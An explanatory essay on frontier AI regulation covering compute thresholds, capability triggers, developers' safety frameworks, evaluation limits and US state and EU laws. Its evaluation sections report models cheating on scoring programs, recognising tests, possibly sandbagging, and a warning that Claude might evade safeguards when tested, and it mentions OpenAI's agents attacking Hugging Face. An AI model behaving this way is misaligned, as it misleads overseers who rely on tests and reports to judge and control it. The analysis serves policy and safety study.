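Training a model with 300 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An inspector could check a developer's reported total against its hardware. If 20,000 chips each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes about 52 days. A developer that reported only a tenth of the total would have to account for the other 47 days of chip use.

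A training run of this size is also hard to hide because it needs a data centre, a large electricity supply and thousands of specialised chips. The suppliers know that a large project is under way, but they may not know what it is. A large company runs many jobs on the same chips, so an outsider would need its internal records to tell how much computing went into one model.

The EU uses training compute to get early notice of large models. According to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The Commission's guidelines, quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, note that developers allocate compute for large models in advance, so they can foresee crossing the threshold. The notification must include the compute estimate and how it was calculated.

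### Where the lines are

President Biden's 2023 executive order set a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but most state bills still take their figure from it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed the same figure for a federal law.

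| Rule | Status | Training compute | Other condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | None |
| California's SB 53 | In force | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | For the main duties, at least $500 million in revenue the year before |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Same revenue test as California's |
| ARI's blueprint | Proposal | At least 10²⁶ FLOP | At least $100 million spent on training AI models in the past year |

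The tenfold difference between the thresholds greatly affects how many models are covered. CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that three models had passed 10²⁶ FLOP by May 2026 and about fifteen more were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Outsiders made these estimates, so the true numbers may be higher.

In the EU, a model above the threshold is only presumed to pose "systemic risk". A provider can contest this by showing that the model's capabilities don't pose such a risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, considering factors such as how many people use it and how autonomously it works. California's legislators considered a weaker version of this power, which would have let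 the attorney general ask them to cover smaller developers, but they dropped it.

### How the proxy decays

If better algorithms reduce the training compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of g each year, a level that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to reach today will take 10²⁶ / gᵗ FLOP in t years.

| Yearly reduction (g) | After one year | After two years | After three years | Falls below 10²⁵ after |
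|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 years |

If the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year, a developer could match a model trained at California's threshold two years later with barely more compute than the EU's threshold. If it falls by a factor of six each year, the compute needed would be well below both thresholds.

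*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate uses data up to 2023 on how well models predict text, so it may not hold for newer methods or for skills such as breaking into computers.

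Some of those methods weaken the link between compute and ability in other ways. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it to favour the attempts that succeed. The EU and California count the compute used for this, but a run that adds 5% to the training total may improve the model's programming by much more than 5%.

Developers can also use more compute when the model is in use, which adds nothing to the training total. If a model has a 20% chance of breaking into a system on each attempt, ten independent attempts give it an 89% chance (1 - 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. The attacker needs no judgement to recognise a successful attempt, because it gets into the system. Real attempts are less independent, so the gain would usually be smaller.

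In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which gives it some of the larger model's ability for a fraction of the compute. The EU counts the compute used to generate those outputs, but this may be far less than the compute used to train the larger model. An earlier version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. Its drafters later removed that tier, and CSIS points out that it could have missed small, powerful models made with other techniques.

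### Whether to raise or lower the line

Better algorithms allow some capable models to stay below a fixed compute threshold, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets push more models above it. In comments on artificialintelligenceact.eu, drafters of the EU's code of practice said they wrote its safety chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

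These two problems require opposite changes to the compute threshold. A legislature that wants to cover only the most advanced developers should raise it as the frontier moves. One concerned about a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, should lower it, because the ability remains dangerous even when developers need less compute to produce it. The AI Act leans towards the first aim. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a model could stop meeting the definition as newer models surpass it, without becoming any safer.

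France and Germany also wanted to raise the EU's compute threshold to spare local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year, but by April the Commission had not committed to a change. The EU amended the AI Act in July, and none of the amendments listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) changes the threshold. The original figure was therefore still in place when the Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August.

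California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature decides whether to adopt them. ARI would have the federal regulator review the compute threshold at fixed intervals and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

### Triggers based on measured ability

A law could instead cover any model that shows a dangerous ability, or any company above a certain size, though each trigger has its own weaknesses.

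| Trigger | Who can check it | When | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, or an inspector with access to its computing records | Before training | Use more efficient methods, or attribute some of the work to another model |
| Measured capability | Skilled testers with access to the model | Once there is a model to test, possibly part-way through training | Decline the test, or submit a version that performs poorly |
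| Company revenue or spending | An auditor | Usually after the financial year ends | Move the work to a partner or a separate company |

The capability trigger is the one most closely tied to the harm that lawmakers care about. It would cover a capable model trained efficiently with 10²⁴ FLOP and exempt a weak one trained wastefully with 10²⁶. But it applies later, when the developer may already be using the model internally or someone may have stolen a copy. It also depends on how well testers draw out the model's capabilities.

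The United States adopted a trigger of this kind in June 2026 for a voluntary scheme. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other officials. The order contains no compute figure and mentions no other dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons.

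Developers may ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says that its section on this scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss important models if major developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow.

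Refusing to cooperate may be harder for developers than the order suggests. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's most advanced models under an export control order while officials were still designing the framework. De Mooy thinks developers probably cooperate because resisting would be worse for them.

The White House met its August deadline but did not disclose what the framework contained (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Public documents do not show developers whether their models will qualify, or outsiders whether the government treats similar models alike.

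One advantage of secrecy is that a developer would find it harder to prepare a model for a test it has not seen. Volkswagen could program its cars to recognise the emissions test because that test was public. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the kinds of ability that count. De Mooy notes that export controls have long worked this way, with officials publishing the encryption key lengths that triggered a review and keeping their assessment methods classified. She suggests a public compute or capability screen alongside the secret tests.

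A separate problem is that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside body can catch its mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI developers for money, assess the models before officials make the final decision.

### Triggers based on the company

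In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating companies rather than models. A law might apply to any developer that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research and development. Many of the risks come from how a company works, such as how well it protects its models from theft and how it uses them internally, rather than from any one finished model.

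Company accounts are easier to audit than an AI model's abilities, and a more efficient algorithm does not by itself exempt a developer that spends heavily. Revenue is a poor guide to danger, however, because a well-funded developer could train a powerful model before it sells anything. Spending is more closely tied to the activity that creates the risk, but an auditor has to separate the cost of training models from the cost of running them for customers.

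Size triggers can also miss small developers that build on other people's advances. A Michigan bill tries to address this by covering any developer that spent more than $5 million in compute on one model and more than $100 million on all its models over the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the $5 million threshold was aimed at DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only about $6 million, although the work leading up to it seems to have cost much more.

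ARI's blueprint also has two conditions, but the spending condition probably excludes few developers now. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours on the chips in the earlier example. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that costs nearly $140 million, more than ARI's $100 million threshold. The condition would matter more as computing became cheaper, because it would exempt small firms that could by then afford such a run.

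Because ARI requires both conditions, the blueprint keeps the main weakness of a compute threshold. A company could spend $2 billion on a series of efficient models, each trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and remain outside the law. Requiring only one of the conditions would cover that company, but would also cover some companies that spend heavily on harmless models. A regulator could then exempt those companies after testing their models, much as the EU lets a provider contest the presumption of systemic risk.

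## AI developers' own safety frameworks and the tests they rest on

Frontier AI developers already use measured ability as a trigger in their own rules. In a safety framework, a developer states which dangerous abilities it tests for, what level of each would require stronger safeguards, and what those safeguards are. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, later counted twelve developers with such frameworks, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

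Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the developer tests a model and adds safeguards if its ability crosses a capability threshold. These safeguards may be filters on what the model will answer, or tighter security around its weights, the numbers that would let a thief run a copy. The duty to add safeguards is input-based, but it is triggered by a measured output, the model's ability.

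| Developer | Version in force | Thresholds | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with new ones; AI systems in a position to commit sabotage; automated research | The company's own plan, beside more demanding recommendations for the whole industry |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too |
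| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 2026 | Critical Capability Levels for misuse, such as cyberattacks, and for models that escape their developer's control | Security and deployment safeguards, and a judgement on whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for known weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use one. For such a model, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, which include classifiers (programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests), vetting for users exempt from the screening, and rewards for anyone who finds a way around it. For the same threshold, Anthropic recommends that all developers in the industry make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a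 catastrophe.

The plan lists inputs, whereas the recommendation concerns the outcome. Anthropic expects to meet both for this threshold but guarantees only its own measures, because attackers adapt. A company can promise to run a classifier, but it can't fully control whether anyone gets past it. For automated research, Anthropic doesn't predict that it will meet the recommendation.

### OpenAI's cyber levels from February to September 2026

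In its framework, OpenAI describes High capability as amplifying existing routes to severe harm and Critical capability as creating new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help.

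On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI called this a precaution in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. The added safeguards mostly applied to customers. OpenAI monitored use of the model automatically and allowed only vetted users to do some advanced security work.

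Six months later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and the views of experts. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. The safeguards now applied to OpenAI's own staff and computers as well as its customers, since a model with such abilities can do damage before its release.

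OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities.

In February and August, OpenAI acted because it could not rule out the higher level. This was a cautious use of an uncertain test, and it imposed costs on the company. But OpenAI also wrote the threshold, chose the tests and judged whether the safeguards were enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's post on the 2025 version, had objected that the framework did not state how much assurance the safeguards had to provide, and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond at the Critical level. OpenAI therefore had to work out much of that response when a model was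 about to require it.

### Why a low score proves little

When a model breaks into a practice network, the tester learns that it has the ability. When it fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have worded the instruction badly, left out a tool or allowed too little time. A test therefore gives a lower bound on what the model can do. To decide that a model is safe to release, a developer needs an upper bound, because users will keep trying after the test ends.

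Testers can easily do too little elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed the first year of its safety policy and admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk of badly underestimating its models was low. Its first policy had also called for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic conceded that it could not confidently predict such a margin with its methods, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

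A developer also has less reason to work hard on these tests than on others. It advertises high scores in mathematics and programming, and will spend weeks finding the setup that produces them. A high score for helping to build a weapon brings extra safeguards and perhaps a delay, and the developer can get a lower one without falsifying anything if it stops looking for a better setup. A carmaker also wants a low reading on an emissions test, but that reading at least means that the car emitted little NOx during the test, while a low score on a capability evaluation may only mean that the tester gave up early.

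A test can also run out of hard tasks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's assessment of its own models, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated. When a model solves nearly every task, its score again shows only its minimum ability, and the developer has to judge from other evidence how much more it can do.

### Several scores for the same model

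METR's time horizon, one of the most widely quoted measures of AI ability, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In June 2026 METR published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The value depended on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR did not consider the figures robust, and it regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

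A model's measured horizon depends on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, completing 40 honestly, cheating on 30 and failing 30. If the tester counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 40%, below the 50% that defines the horizon, so these tasks lie beyond it. Discarding the attempts with cheating gives 40 out of 70, or 57%, which puts the tasks within the horizon. Counting cheating as success gives 70%. Success rates decline gradually as tasks get longer, so a moderate change in the rate can move the horizon a long way. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest estimate of the horizon was more than 23 times the lowest.

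Cheating also weakens the rule that a success proves an ability. A model that tricks the scoring program has shown that it can find and exploit a software flaw against the owner's wishes, not that it can do a week of engineering. That ability matters for a cyber threshold even if the time horizon does not reflect it.

GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ for another reason, the software that connects the model to the test. The test places a model in unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve, and the model must work out the rules and the goal. The connecting software, called a harness, passes the model each situation, stores its notes and carries out its moves. On 3 September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

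The foundation uses 62.7% to compare models, because every developer's model gets the same harness. For a safety threshold, the higher figure is more useful because it is a better lower bound on the model's ability, and an attacker would not limit himself to a neutral harness. If the threshold for a dangerous ability were 80%, a company that ran only the standard version would report that its model was safely below it.

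### Models that recognise a test

A tester who avoids all these mistakes may still get a misleading result if the model behaves differently under test. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, studied this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). The researchers placed models in more than 180 situations that allowed covert action, such as hiding a mistake or sabotaging a task. They also trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against such conduct before acting, and its rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%.

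But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models becoming better at recognizing tests.

Tests may understate how often a model misbehaves if it can recognise them. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves 2% of the time when it takes a situation to be real. Its misbehaviour rate in testing is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 2% = 0.4%. If it takes all its ordinary work to be real, its rate there is 2%, five times higher. These numbers are invented, and a developer would not know the true ones, because a model can recognise a test without its written reasoning showing it.

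Apollo's experiment examined how models behave. There is less direct evidence that they also hide what they can do, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists sandbagging as a subject for research but sets no thresholds for it. A model that sandbagged on a weapons test would undermine the framework, which requires safeguards only if the model scores well.

Developers have since treated test recognition as a continuing problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, reports a similar warning in the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, that Claude, the company's family of models, might change its behaviour or try to get round safeguards when it infers that someone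 is testing it.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that detected the emissions test, so investigators could look for it and a law could ban it. A language model may learn from its training to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and without a separate piece of code for the purpose. Developers can make tests more like ordinary work, as regulators did by testing cars on the road, and can monitor the model in real use. But although researchers could measure real exhaust on a Californian motorway, developers need to know what a model can do in an attack before a real one happens.

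### A threshold inside the margin of error

Anthropic's threshold for automated research tested the framework in the autumn of 2026. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company can also reach the threshold through "dramatic acceleration", meaning that AI capabilities improve at double the earlier rate for reasons that probably include automated research. In the policy's example, a normal year brings a threefold increase in computing and a threefold gain in algorithms, for a combined ninefold advance. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold advance (9 × 9).

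In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an older version of the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public report along the lines that the two had discussed.

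METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main estimate, that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. Staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, which shows that doubling overall progress is very different from doubling one person's output.

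The threshold of 2 lies well inside the interval, so the measurement could not settle whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Opinions differed within METR. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article co-written with a bot, reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the autumn findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed it by then.

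On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, the filing justifies this by how fast the company is progressing overall and by the abilities it expects future models to have, not by what its current models can do. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on an expected doubling.

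Such a rule makes sense because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear trend will respond late. Acting on a forecast is more cautious, as it was when OpenAI could not rule out Critical, but it also leaves outsiders with much less to check. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how fast it expects them to improve, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

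### How the promises changed

The threshold matters less than it once did because Anthropic has changed what happens when a model crosses it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under the original policy, Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

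Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, dropped that unconditional promise. The current version commits Anthropic to delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

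Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops and the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The revision also replaced fixed lists of safeguards, known as AI Safety Levels, with a recommendation that developers make a convincing case that their systems are safe. This suits a technology that changes quickly. It also moved the policy from a nearly prescriptive standard towards a management-based one, and Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

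Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, listed ways in which Anthropic had fallen short of its reputation, including the loss of its commitment to slow or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of costly decisions, such as supporting California's AI law, delaying the release of Mythos and filtering biological questions aggressively. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi accepts that these decisions cost the company a good deal. They are evidence that its managers will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but outsiders cannot use them to predict when the managers will do so next, which the old promise was meant to make possible.

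A year earlier, OpenAI had made its own rules depend on what rivals released. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's previous framework ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a medium risk, while the April 2025 revision allowed it to release even a model that posed a Critical risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. OpenAI said it would first confirm that real-world risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The revision also reduced the risk levels from four to two and removed political persuasion from the framework.

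In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for its legal duties and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. In July OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Axios later reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by late November, so the largest changes of the summer, such as pausing work on Astra, were decisions about particular models.

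Google DeepMind has revised its framework three times since May 2024. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions so that the strictest rules would apply to the most serious threats, and described how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, describes these levels and a stronger security standard as real improvements. But it calls the new section on governance thin and criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement, with little external accountability.

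The argument from competition has some force, because a pause by one company would not stop the others. But if two developers each promise to wait only when they have a clear lead, neither has to wait when they are level, and each can truthfully cite the other as the reason. Such promises constrain developers least in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. They could work better if each company could verify its rival's progress and safeguards, which companies mostly cannot do now.

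### What an outsider can verify

Anyone can read the frameworks, compare versions and see whether the reports are published on time. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and state where it has removed material. About once a year, it commissions a third party to check whether it followed its policy's main procedures. Anthropic says this review concerns "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the review does not assess whether the procedures are adequate.

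Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide on adequacy and then inform the board. The company must obtain an outside review only if a report covers a model that it has concluded crosses the automated research threshold and the public version omits too much for a reader to judge the report's conclusions. Company bodies decide whether both conditions hold. The November determination was based on future models, so it is unclear whether it triggers this duty. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees oversee the company's mission, can also ask for a review.

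In practice Anthropic has allowed more scrutiny than its policy demands, on varying terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR but removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR could publish its general conclusions and disclose that redactions had occurred. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster, but he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). His argument is reasonable for training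 methods but harder to apply to a plain statement of how fast the company expects its models to improve.

Anthropic has since given six outside researchers the same access as employees, according to The Korea Times. The researchers may be able to see whether testers tried hard enough and whether safeguards work as described, much as INPO's visiting engineers can watch a plant's staff at work. The public would still depend on what the researchers are free to report.

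For now, outsiders mostly learn of failures because a developer discloses them. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had doubted the value of risk reports but changed his mind after finding alarming facts that the company did not have to publish. Such candour makes the rest of a report more believable, but a reader can't tell what a less candid company would have left out.

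Good results are no easier to confirm. In October Anthropic marked as complete a published safety goal to develop an automated method that would match or beat everyone in its public reward programme combined at finding weaknesses in its classifiers. This was an output-based standard with a clear comparison, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes how the company compared the two sets of findings over nearly five months. Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result itself, though an outside team could repeat the exercise if it had the same access to the classifiers.

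The company can also rewrite the framework if its board approves and it publishes the new text by the day the changes take effect. On 19 November, when Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe and under human control (Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026)). This promise goes further than the policy, which commits Anthropic to wait only while it is ahead. But he named no test for whether the company had waited long enough.

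## Laws that make AI developers write and follow a safety framework

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to have a safety framework and lets the state fine a developer that breaks its own. A company's board can still revise its framework but can no longer abolish it. New York's RAISE Act will impose nearly the same duties from January 2027, and Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to reduce the risks as well as document them.

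### What the three states require

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on ten topics. The developer must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, how it applies safeguards when a model crosses a threshold, and how it reviews whether the safeguards are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover the security of model weights, incident response, the use of outside assessors and internal governance.

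The law covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

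These are management-based standards, because the developer chooses what the framework contains. Suppose one company promises to withhold any model that completes half of a set of hacking tasks, and another promises that senior staff will weigh the evidence. Both have described how they use thresholds and assessments, and California's law does not rank the first promise above the second. The version of the RAISE Act in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists the same ten topics but requires the developer to describe them "in detail". That requirement could give New York's attorney general a better case against the second company for being vague, but not for having weak safeguards.

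A few duties are prescriptive. With each new model, a developer must publish a report that gives the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also include a summary of their risk assessments. A developer must review its framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. Large developers must also regularly send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

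California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives it 72 hours. Illinois also allows 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

California and New York define an incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, whether the attack had to be reported would probably have depended on this last category, unless it had caused injuries or enormous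 losses.

Developers can be fined for a missing or incomplete document, an unreported incident, a misleading statement or a failure to follow their framework. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the same figures for Illinois. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these fines.

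New York is also creating a developer-funded office in its Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. The office can make rules and demand more information, which gives it broader powers than California's Office of Emergency Services has under SB 53.

Illinois is the only one of the three to require an outside check. From January 2028, large developers must undergo an independent audit every year, which Latham & Watkins describes as a compliance audit. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duty to have a framework starts the same month, and the disclosure and whistleblower duties start in January 2027. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), sees the audit as a move from transparency to verification.

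California and New York both considered requiring developers to hire an outside evaluator, but dropped the requirement. CSIS reports that California's legislators added it in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York removed its version after fierce opposition. New York also dropped whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California kept that protection for employees who work on safety risks, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report dangers internally.

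### The European duty to decide whether a risk is acceptable

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its hardware adequately secure.

The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties. The code's Safety and Security chapter sets out five steps for providers.

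1. **Identify.** The provider must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others that its model might pose.
2. **Analyse.** It tests the model, works out how harm could come about, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be.
3. **Decide.** It compares the result with levels of risk that it defined beforehand in measurable terms, and leaves a margin for error.
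4. **Mitigate.** If the risk is not acceptable, it adds safeguards, restricts the model or holds it back, and then assesses the risk again.
5. **Report.** It sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, including its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable.

Suppose a provider has decided that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete 50% of a set of attacks on practice networks. The model completes 42%, but the provider thinks its testers may have missed up to ten percentage points of the model's ability. The model could therefore reach 52%, so the provider has to treat it as needing the stronger safeguards. A state law would require the provider to follow such a rule if it had written one. The European code requires the provider to have a rule of this kind but lets it choose the 50% threshold.

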